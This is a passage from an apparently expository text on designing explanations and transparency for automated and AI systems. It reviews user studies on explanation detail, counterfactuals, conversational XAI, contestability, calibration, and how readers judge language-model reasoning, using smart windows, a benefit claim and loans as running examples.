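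Kizilcec randomly gave 103 students one of three explanations of their grade. The shortest stated the grade in one sentence. The medium one added that the system had adjusted the grade for markers' bias and accuracy, and named the statistical procedure. The longest also listed the original marks and the adjustments. Students then answered questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

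| Explanation | Mean trust when the grade was lower than expected | Mean trust when the grade was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others did after the shortest or longest explanation, but not after the medium one. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of detail made no reliable difference to trust. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much", and might explain the procedure when a result surprises someone.

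The experiment's result applies only to disappointed students, who were about as distrustful after the longest explanation as after the shortest. Later writers, including Schor and colleagues, often cite it as broader evidence that too much information erodes trust. The samples were also small, with three groups of 30 to 39 people, each split again by expectations. The medium explanation presented the adjustment as a correction for bias, so reassurance may have helped as much as detail. Most importantly, trust is not the same as understanding. A student who saw her original marks and lost confidence in the algorithm might have had good reason to, and a teacher who withheld the marks to keep her trust would be hiding evidence.

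In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied detail by comparing two versions of the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. Both versions calculated the rating in the same way, using a list of 600 words, each with a positive or negative weight. One version showed only the overall rating on a coloured gauge. The other also highlighted each word as the user typed, in a colour that showed how the program had interpreted it.

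In the first study, 74 people saw a demonstration of each version and then wrote about an emotional experience with each. Beforehand, they expected the version with highlighting to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version. Some of those who preferred the plain gauge had noticed mistakes in the highlighting. For one person, the program had marked their bleakest word, "isolated", as unimportant. Thirteen people called the highlighting distracting, though scores on a mental workload questionnaire did not differ between the versions.

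Almost a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said that it considered the context or the writing as a whole, when it only counted words. With less information, these people overestimated what the gauge could do. This is a serious drawback of simple displays, and asking only about satisfaction would not have revealed it.

In the second study, the researchers interviewed 12 students and could analyse ten of the interviews. Half of the students saw the highlighting as they wrote, while the others could reveal it afterwards with a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". Several wanted only the most emotional words highlighted. Some were puzzled that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, even though researchers have linked frequent use of the word to low mood. Others assumed that the gauge compared the number of positive and negative words, so they were confused when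 mostly green text got a negative rating. This could happen because one strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones.

After pressing the button, one student tried pressing it again for further explanation, but there was none. This gave Springer and Whittaker the idea of using progressive disclosure, in which people get a simple account first and more detail each time they ask. Software designers had long used the same approach to keep advanced controls out of beginners' way. The E-meter might first show the rating, then a one-sentence explanation that it weighs positive and negative words. Further presses would show the few words that mattered most, then the rest, and finally how the researchers had collected their data. Springer and Whittaker's studies show why this might help, but they did not test the full sequence.

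They also suggest that users may benefit if the first layer hides possible errors. That is good advice for getting people to accept a system, but it leaves them poorly informed. On average, the E-meter's rating was wrong by about 16 points out of 100. The first layer could include this in a few words, so that users who read no further would know not to take a rating of 55 too seriously.

A better approach is to order the layers by how much people would lose by missing them. The council's letter could open with the refusal, the two paydays, the chance of qualifying in June and the deadline for requesting a review. The wording of the rule could go on the second page, with the full record available on request. The deadline is a procedural detail, but it belongs on the first page because a claimant who didn't turn the page could miss it and lose her right to a review.

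More recent work has not produced a general answer about the right amount of detail. Dehling and Sunyaev (2023), in *A Design Theory for Transparency of Information Privacy Practices*, treat this as a trade-off between too little information and too much. *From Opacity to Transparency*, which covers the use of AI to assess job applicants and employees, describes the effects of transparency as still somewhat ambiguous. Transparency may reduce interviewees' stress, for example, but may also encourage opportunism. The right amount of detail probably depends on what people are trying to do, which is a reason to let them choose how much to see.

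### In whose words

Asking people what they want to know can also reveal which words they distrust. *This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, describes design sessions with 30 social media users. They sorted cards with possible topics by importance, sketched a report on how a platform recommends content, and commented on extracts from real privacy policies. The researchers turned the participants' ideas into four mock-ups, which 16 of the participants returned to discuss.

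Participants most wanted to know how platforms used their personal data to choose content, what users could change, and which data the platforms exchanged with other companies. They had little interest in technical details. They also didn't want to read about a recommendation system's goals or who benefited from it, because they assumed the goal was profit and advertisers benefited.

Participants disliked flattery and noncommittal phrases such as "we may receive and process information about your location". One paraphrased a promise of relevant content as "Look how lucky you are that we are gathering your data." Luria recommends specific, direct wording with examples. One participant praised a policy that explained how a search for mountain bikes could lead to an advert for sports equipment on another site. He could understand from the example what the company did without knowing its term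 for the practice.

The four mock-ups belonged to an imaginary platform:

- The first displayed the user's own data and activity as large numbers and charts. People liked the look of it, but some saw no use for a count of their posts, and one said it made her feel monitored.
- The second listed what the platform had guessed about the user, such as her politics, and the evidence for each guess. Many found it the most useful so far, even if they disliked the guessing.
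- The third let users change some of their data and see how their recommendations changed. Participants tended to skip its written explanation and go straight to this feature, though some thought they would use it only once.
- The fourth showed which data came from or went to other companies, and let users drag items out of the shared area. Some wanted one button for common settings, because adjusting every item separately would be tedious.

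Such sessions are good for finding needs that designers have overlooked, but they cannot show how common those needs are. The participants came from an online research platform and rated themselves fairly high on technical orientation. They were also reacting to pictures, and one said she would feel safer on a platform that published such a report, although the platform did not exist and nobody could have checked the report's figures. Attractive, frank-looking pages may therefore lead people to trust a platform before they have evidence that it is trustworthy.

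Users' preferences are also an incomplete guide to what a platform should disclose. Participants were not especially worried about content that the algorithm hid from them, perhaps because people rarely notice what they don't see. Researchers and regulators may care a lot about hidden content, and a platform that left out information about it because users ranked it low would be neglecting the public interest.

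### Designs that comply but still hide information

An organisation can satisfy a duty to disclose while making the information hard to find or use. Guo and Wei call one version of this "compliance by displacement", in which a platform provides its explanations, evidence or controls but makes them inconvenient to reach. For example, it could meet a duty to explain its rankings with a help page five taps away. An audit of interaction depth would expose this. But if a regulator then required an explanation beside every post, the platform could add the words "Suggested for you", which have a depth of 0 and explain almost nothing. An auditor therefore has to record what a cue contains as well as where it is.

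Companies can also hide information by leaving it off a readable page. Norval and colleagues warn that companies could use disclosure interfaces to whitewash questionable practices, steer people away from certain information or summarise it too broadly. Suppose the exercise app's advertising profile lists "running" and "pop music" but omits its guess that the user is depressed. Everything on the page is true, so she has no reason to look further. The omission would show up only in the raw files or in an inspection of the company's systems.

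A designer in Schor and colleagues' study suggested imagining a malicious engineer who follows the standard to the letter. If a lender had three or four reasons for refusing a loan, this engineer would give the applicant the most offensive one. A lender trying to avoid complaints could instead give the reason that was hardest to dispute. Both choices would satisfy a requirement to give "an explanation". Requiring all the main reasons in order of weight would leave less room for either.

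The placement of information within a text can also mislead. Luria showed participants a policy that described how a platform scanned private messages and, in the same passage, warned that recipients could read the messages. The warning was accurate, but one participant thought it was meant to distract from the company's own use of the messages. Luria recommends keeping the two subjects apart.

Regulators have begun to treat design as part of compliance. Writing in 2022, Norval and colleagues cite the French data protection authority's fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook over cookies. They thought regulators were paying much less attention to the design of the data that people receive on request, although the GDPR requires this data to be intelligible and lets regulators issue reprimands when it is not.

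## Letting users question the system and act on the answers

Even a well-designed page can leave out what a particular user wants to know. Interrogating a system means putting one's own questions about a particular event to it, or to its records, and getting answers. The window owner might ask why her windows opened, learn that the average temperature was too high, and then wonder why the heating had not come on. She cannot find out if the designer prepared an answer only to the first question.

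In their 2001 essay *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards made an early case for letting users question context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer. They wanted such systems to be intelligible, meaning that users can find out what a system has detected or inferred, how it did so and what it is doing as a result. Designers cannot settle everything in advance, because sensors miss much of what matters to people. A thermometer can measure a room's temperature, but not whether the room is too hot for someone who has just come back from a run.

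Their example of an intelligible system is an ordinary thermostat. It displays its target temperature, so a person in a sweltering room who sees a sensible setting can work out that the cooling has failed. If someone hid the thermostat or removed its display, the equipment would run just as well, but she could no longer tell a fault from a bad setting.

Bellotti and Edwards also objected to the common practice of having one component interpret the sensors and another act on the result. The second component cannot show how the first reached its result. A window controller that receives only an average has this problem, so designers may have to change the sensing and storage components as well as the screen.

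### Five kinds of question

The table applies five common kinds of question to the cold night. The heating's setting of 19°C is invented.

| Question | Answer for the owner | What the system needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The windows opened at 02:40. | A log of events |
| Why? | The average of the three sensors was 24.7°C, above the 24°C limit, because the bedroom sensor read 41. | A record that links the opening to the readings |
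| Why not? ("Why didn't the heating come on?") | The heating uses the same average, which was above its setting of 19°C. | The heating's rule as well as the windows' rule |
| What if? ("What if I leave out the bedroom sensor?") | The average falls to 16.5°C and the heating comes on. The windows stay open until you shut them. | A way to test the rules on other readings without moving anything |
| How do I change it? | Leave the bedroom sensor out of the average, shut the windows and replace the sensor. | A list of what this user can change, and the effect of each change |

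A provenance record can answer the first two questions. "Why not" is harder to answer because many logs record only what happened. Bellotti and Edwards call the answer to "what if" feedforward, which tells the user what an action will do before she takes it. They pair it with confirmation, which shows her what she has just done.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matches a similar list of questions to explainable AI (XAI) techniques. For example, a ranking of the factors behind a decision answers "why", and a form with editable values answers "what if". No single technique answers every question on the list, so a system that offers only one kind of explanation will leave some unanswered.

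The type of answer also affects how much people learn. In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a context-aware system's behaviour with different automatic explanations, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did improved understanding and trust. Explanations of why it had not acted differently led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately. A designer with room for only one prepared answer should therefore probably explain why the system acted as it did. But the researchers chose which explanation each person saw, so the result is weak evidence of how well a "why not" answer serves somebody who has asked for one, such as an owner who wants to know why the heating has not come on.

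### The smallest change that alters the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. For example, the windows would have stayed shut if the bedroom sensor had read 39°C or less.

More formally, let *f* be the system, *x* its inputs and *f(x)* the outcome. A counterfactual is another set of inputs, *x′*, that minimizes the distance *d(x, x′)* while *f(x′)* differs from *f(x)*. For a refused loan, *f(x′)* would have to be an approval. The distance measures the size of the change, and somebody has to decide how to calculate it.

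That decision matters even with three sensors. The readings of 16, 17 and 41 add up to 74, and the windows stay shut at 72 or less, so the total has to fall by two degrees. If distance means the total number of degrees changed, there are several smallest changes, including lowering the bedroom reading from 41 to 39, lowering the living-room reading from 16 to 14, and taking one degree off each. If the designer uses straight-line distance instead, the smallest change takes two-thirds of a degree off every reading. All of these answers are correct, but only the first singles out the faulty sensor. To favour it, the designer has to add a criterion to the definition, such as a preference for changing a reading that disagrees with its neighbours.

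The figure of 39 can also mislead. It is the point where the decision changes and is unrelated to the bedroom's true temperature, which is probably about 18.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that people readily misinterpret counterfactuals. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation showed the smallest changes that would raise an applicant's score to a given level. Seven of the nine assumed that the factors in this explanation were the most important causes of the original score. By the same reasoning, an owner who learned that a living-room reading of 14 would have kept her windows shut might replace the living-room sensor.

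Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make, such as being six years older when applying for a loan. Software can exclude age, but Xuan and colleagues point out that a counterfactual also depends on how factors relate to one another. Advice to find a better-paid job could hurt an applicant's chances if changing jobs resets her length of employment to zero and the model gives a lower score for that.

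The council would have granted the claimant housing benefit if she had earned £700 less in May. That is accurate but bad advice. She would also have qualified if her employer had paid her on 30 April instead of 1 May, because the council would then have counted only one payday in May. She cannot move her payday either, but this answer shows that the decision depended on a single day. A counterfactual that is useless as advice can therefore be good evidence for a challenge, and software that filters out every impossible change would hide that evidence from her.

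Counterfactuals also go out of date. Suppose a lender tells an applicant in March that an extra £200 a month would have been enough. By September she earns it, but the lender has retrained its model and refuses her again. The statement about March is still true, but she took it as a promise about the future. Similarly, if a software update lowered the windows' limit to 22°C, the highest bedroom reading that would keep them shut on such a night would drop from 39 to 33. A lender should at least date its advice and warn that the model may change. It could also commit to honouring the advice for a fixed period.

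### Trying out different inputs

An interactive explanation lets people change the inputs and see how the outcome changes, so they can find their own counterfactuals. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 199 adults in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk. The algorithm used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. The researchers built it for the study from invented student profiles.

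The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five web pages. The control page listed only the attributes. Two pages let people browse fixed profiles and see the decision on each, and the other two let them alter a profile and see whether the decision changed. One page of each pair also had a chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two improvements would help an applicant more. Because most people would guess that better grades help even without understanding the algorithm, the researchers hid the names of some attributes and asked what effect raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" would have. The averages below are the study's statistical estimates.

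| Page | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profiles and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People who could alter profiles answered about two more questions correctly, and those who saw the chart answered about one more. Education and technical literacy made no clear difference to how much the pages helped. Cheng and colleagues write that all four explanations beat the control page, but their figures show no reliable advantage for fixed profiles without a chart. Even with the best page, people got more than a third of the questions wrong. Some of the gain may come from the extra time people spent, although exploring an algorithm inevitably takes time.

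None of the pages changed how much people trusted the algorithm. One participant still felt uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Another wanted an interview to "sell my case" to an admissions officer, and a better explanation would not have satisfied that wish.

### Questions in ordinary language

People using an interactive page have to know which input to change, whereas a chatbot lets them ask in their own words. In a typical design, a language model identifies the user's question and selects a technique for answering it. Ordinary software then applies that technique to the actual decision system, and the language model puts the result into words. This division makes the chatbot less likely to invent a cause for the decision, though it can still describe a correct result badly.

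*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) reports an early experiment in which half the participants discussed explanations of an image-recognition model with a human expert, while the other half read about the explanations on their own. Comprehension improved significantly only in the group that talked with an expert.

Language models have not yet matched that result. In a study by He and colleagues, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got the advice without explanations, and another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. Two groups used chatbots with menus of set questions, and the last could type anything to a chatbot based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

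The groups' average accuracy ranged from 62 to 67 per cent, with no reliable differences. But explanations made people more likely to follow bad advice. When participants' first judgement was right and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 29 per cent for those using the dashboard and 11 per cent for those using the GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot users also spent the longest on the study, 62 minutes on average.

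Of the four groups given explanations, the GPT-4 group also did worst on an objective measure of understanding, which compared the three factors that mattered most to each person's own decision with the factors that most influenced the AI. The measure is imperfect because someone can understand an AI system well and still disagree with it. The study's abstract reports that conversation improved understanding, but the study's own test did not support that hypothesis. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan, so its results need confirmation.

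*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a simpler alternative, a written list of questions and answers. The 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. The model made errors such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. All participants saw charts of how the model used each factor, and later worked without the chatbot or the list.

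| | Chatbot | Written questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 |

None of these differences was reliable. Both groups predicted better than the model, whose average error was 121, but they may have relied on common sense about cycling. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the comparison, though 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants also made only modest use of the help. The written list was a strong alternative, however, because the researchers based it partly on questions people had asked in earlier tests. A window maker could likewise put a button marked "Why did the windows open?" in its app before paying for a chatbot.

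A chatbot may be more useful when it corrects a mistaken assumption behind a question. In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, people often held on to a misreading even after a chatbot had shown them the right kind of explanation. Nobody had told them what was wrong with their first inference, so the researchers built a chatbot that first states what the explanation on the screen cannot show and then supplies one that can answer the question. If the owner asked which sensor was faulty while looking at a counterfactual, such a chatbot would tell her that several readings could have kept the windows shut, then show her the history of each sensor.

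They tested it on 316 people, who saw one of two kinds of explanation. Some saw how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Others saw curves showing how the score would change if one factor varied. Afterwards, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people answered correctly.

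| Help during the learning stage | Factor scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and adds another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But the online study had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of discussing the explanation at all. Chatbot users also had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10.

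Of their questions, 77.5 per cent went beyond what the on-screen explanation could answer. The figure is approximate because a language model sorted the questions, and the requirement to keep asking may have raised it. Even so, it suggests that one fixed explanation would leave many people with unanswered questions.

### Controls with a stated scope and duration

Once people have an answer, they may want to correct data, change a rule, switch off a device or appeal. Each action can have effects they don't expect, so the interface should show what each control affects and for how long.

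Suppose the window app has a button labelled "Ignore bedroom sensor". If it applies only to the windows, the heating will keep using the false average of 24.7°C and stay off. If it applies until further notice, the owner may forget to turn it off after replacing the sensor. Then, on a summer afternoon with the living room at 21°C, the hall at 22°C and the bedroom at 30°C, the windows would stay shut while the bedroom overheated, because the average without the bedroom is 21.5°C. With the bedroom included, the average would be 24.3°C and the windows would open. A better label would be "Windows and heating will ignore this sensor until you replace it", provided the system does then use the new one. Guo and Wei's audit found that social media controls rarely come with such a statement.

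Changing a rule can hide a fault. If the owner raises the limit from 24°C to 26°C, the windows will stay shut at an average of 24.7°C, but the heating will stay off. She could discover this before confirming the change if the app showed her what every device that uses the average would do under the new limit.

Switching something off can leave the problem in place or create a new one. If the owner unplugs the bedroom sensor, the controller might keep using the sensor's last reading, 41, and nothing would change. If the controller counted the missing reading as zero, the average would fall to 11°C and the heating might run all day. Cutting the power to the whole system would stop further mistakes, but it might also stop the log and leave the windows open.

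Corrections to data also have a scope. An applicant may persuade a lender to delete an income figure that belonged to somebody else. She still needs to know whether the lender will reconsider her application or only use the right figure next time. If the wrong figure came from a credit reference agency, other lenders may keep receiving it until the agency corrects its own file.

Bellotti and Edwards suggest matching the form of control to how sure the system's designers can be of what the user wants:

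- If there is only slight doubt, the system can act, as long as the user can easily correct it.
- If there is significant doubt, it should ask her to confirm the action first.
- If there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer her a choice.

Many people found Microsoft Word's automatic corrections infuriating because they were hard to stop or undo. Automatic windows could open on their own on a warm afternoon when all three sensors agree, but wait for the owner's approval when one reads 24 degrees above the others. The need for approval also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong capital letter takes a moment to fix, whereas a ground-floor window that opens by mistake while the owner is on holiday could let in a burglar.

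### Contestability by design

Unlike the owner, who can change how her windows work, the housing benefit claimant cannot change the council's rule. She has to contest the decision, which means formally challenging it to try to have it reviewed or changed. Automation can take away people's chance to put unfair decisions right. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that people have this chance with human officials because they can generally follow the officials' decisions, even complicated ones.

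Contestability by design means building the means to challenge decisions into a system from the start, instead of sending unhappy people to a general complaints office later. In the council's case, it would affect several parts of the system:

- The refusal letter carries a reference number that leads a reviewer to the exact payments and the version of the rule behind the decision.
- The claimant can dispute a particular item, for example by noting that the two payments cover eight weeks' work.
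- The reviewer can consider a longer period and overturn the result, as well as checking the addition.
- The council does not treat the refusal as final, for instance by closing her file, until the review is over.
- Successful challenges go to the people who maintain the rule.

These features are hard to add afterwards. If the software can store only one monthly total, a reviewer who accepts that the claimant is right may have nowhere to enter her annual income. Without the last feature, the council would treat each successful challenge as an exception, paying this claimant and then refusing the next person with two paydays in a month.

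Walmsley's argument that people can contest a decision without fully understanding the system is convincing in cases like this one. The claimant knows what she earns in a year, so she can tell that the result is wrong even if she knows nothing about the calculation. Other people may object to a council deciding such claims automatically at all, and explaining the calculation would not settle that objection. Requiring people to understand a system before they challenge it would also give organisations a reason to keep their systems obscure, because more opaque systems would be harder to challenge.

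The argument has limits. People cannot contest a decision they have never heard about, such as an algorithm's choice not to show them a job advert. They may also miss an error if they don't know what a normal result looks like. If the claimant doesn't have to find the fault, the reviewer must, and that requires access to the records and the skill to interpret them. A reviewer who understands no more than the claimant can only repeat the original decision or guess.

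The argument doesn't excuse the council from explaining its decisions either. An explanation also helps people whom the council was right to refuse, because they can see that an appeal would probably fail. If all 780 refused claimants appealed because they couldn't judge their chances, and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 390 hours. Claimants with good cases would wait in the same queue, some with rent already overdue.

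## Testing whether users understand

The window owner and the claimant can act on an explanation only if they have understood it. A designer cannot establish that by rereading her own text, so somebody has to test the explanation with users. The result depends heavily on what the test measures, because people can like an explanation and feel that they understand it but still be wrong about the system.

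### Six measures

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Example for the smart windows |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings | "The app explains things well" |
| Felt understanding | Ratings | "I understand why my windows open" |
| Trust | Ratings, or whether people follow the system | "I would leave the windows on automatic while I'm away" |
| Prediction | New cases with known answers | Will the windows open if the sensors read 20, 21 and 30? (No, the average is 23.7) |
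| Error detection | A mixture of faulty and sound cases | On which of these five nights was something wrong? |
| Successful action | A task with a result | Get the house warm again |

Researchers often use questionnaires because they are cheap and work for almost any system. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes the understanding people report from the understanding they show in a task, and notes that the two often differ.

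Users can also pass one task and fail another. An owner who knows the averaging rule can predict that readings of 16, 17 and 41 will open the windows, yet never wonder why a bedroom would be at 41°C on a cold night. Another owner may spot the faulty sensor and unplug it, but fail to fix the problem because the controller keeps using the sensor's last reading. Xuan and colleagues add that a prediction test does not directly show whether people have understood the explanation. People may, for instance, mistake an explanation of one decision for a general rule.

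### Confidence and correctness

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose three owners each predict what the windows will do in ten situations, and each gets six right.

- Ana says she is 90 per cent sure every time. She is overconfident by 30 percentage points.
- Ben says he is 60 per cent sure every time. He is well calibrated, but he cannot tell his good answers from his bad ones.
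- Cleo is certain of five answers, all of them right, and 20 per cent sure of the other five, of which one is right. She is well calibrated and also knows which answers to check.

A test that counted only correct answers would give them the same score, but in practice Ana is the most likely to replace a working sensor without checking the log first.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared how well people thought they could predict a program's output with how well they actually could. Their 200 participants saw 20 short restaurant reviews that the program had labelled positive or negative, then predicted how it would label new ones. The program added up scores for individual words, so it made odd mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good" as positive. How predictable participants found the program had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well they predicted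 its labels.

Different things influenced how predictable people found the program and how well they predicted it. People who saw the important words highlighted found the program more predictable than people who saw the same information as a bar chart, but they predicted it no better. When the researchers added random noise to the program, predictions got worse, yet people felt just as able to make them, though each noisy version had only 25 users. In a more flexible analysis, however, there was a modest link between felt predictability and correct answers, and people who trusted the program more tended to predict it less well.

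### When a visible model hides its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference came from the presentation.

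The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people using the hidden eight-feature model, although following them would have helped. On ordinary apartments, people who adjusted the model's prediction did worse on average than the model alone.

The participants then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, produced the same pattern.

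In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm from seeing the formula did not appear. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm returned, but it was no longer statistically significant among those warned that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, showing a model's workings by default is risky, but a designer can reduce the risk. For example, before showing how the system calculates the average, the window app could point out that the bedroom sensor reads 24 degrees above the others.

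The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. She moved too little if the model was correct and too far if it had overpriced the apartment, but the weight is 0.5 in both cases. Studies of reliance therefore need to score responses to good and bad advice separately. The loan experiment by He and colleagues did this, which is how it found that explanations led people to abandon correct answers. An average over all the advice could have hidden this over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice.

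### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let a researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when given a real reason (being in a rush), and 93 per cent agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

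Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and the third got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

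| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the algorithm (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Felt understanding of how it processed data (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| People who chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations made people feel they understood, and four of those people overrode the mother's wishes. But the groups were tiny and everyone had a background in information technology, so the result is more a reason to run a larger study than a finding to rely on.

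Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a test of users' understanding with 189 Americans. Participants chose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also read an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. Another read a useful one, for example that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

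People given useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. But the groups given useful and empty explanations were equally satisfied with the software that advised them. The difference in error between useful explanations and none was not statistically significant, though the difference in bonuses earned for accuracy was. Satisfaction with the practice session was more closely related to people's own scores than to the type of explanation. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with the session than no explanation did.

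Other studies also suggest that empty or poor explanations do not reliably win people's trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that explanations that made little sense to people in an image-recognition experiment led them to underestimate the system's accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised the trust people reported and sometimes lowered it. Even when explanations do raise trust, they may not improve understanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), they raised people's overall trust scores but not their scores for understanding and predictability, which were one part of the questionnaire.

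Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Without the empty explanations, a designer may credit the content of an explanation with an effect that any polite sentence would have had.

### What people gain from a model's written reasoning

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied whether a language model's written reasoning helps readers judge its answer, which is a separate question from whether the reasoning is faithful. Each of the 125 participants, all of whom had finished high school, judged eight answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

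| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

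The researchers conclude that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures do not support this for the full reasoning, which led people to accept more right answers but barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, though that argument led people to accept wrong answers in only about four more judgements per hundred. Arguments on both sides did best at stopping people from accepting wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, all these differences are uncertain, and even the best groups did only about ten percentage points better than chance.

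People were poor judges of whether the full reasoning helped them. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 36 per cent and 67 per cent when they rated it as unhelpful. Readers may do better when confusing reasoning makes them suspicious, at least in a test where half the answers are wrong. With a model that is nearly always right, the same suspicion would lead them to reject correct answers.

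The layout of a model's reasoning also affects how well people find errors in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats, with errors planted in some examples. Thirteen people preferred the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, and eleven preferred plain step-by-step reasoning. People located 57 per cent of the errors in the plan format and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the sound examples. With step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the sound examples. The gap in finding errors is much wider than the gap in preference, though each percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements.

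Any test of users' understanding should count false alarms, because a person who calls everything faulty will catch every error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to each judge one piece of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Participants flagged an error in 69 per cent of the examples that contained a contradiction, 66 per cent of those with an invented detail and 39 per cent of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 15.5 per cent of the sound examples, so some of the 39 per cent were probably guesses. Omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in the ordinary output of six models.

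Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to notice errors but did not change how much they trusted the model. The more people agreed with the verdict, the more they trusted the model (a correlation of 0.82), and people who had flagged an error trusted it less (−0.45). Park and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people who trust a model examine it less, but it could equally mean that spotting an error sensibly lowered people's trust.

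### Showing people a chatbot's internal activity

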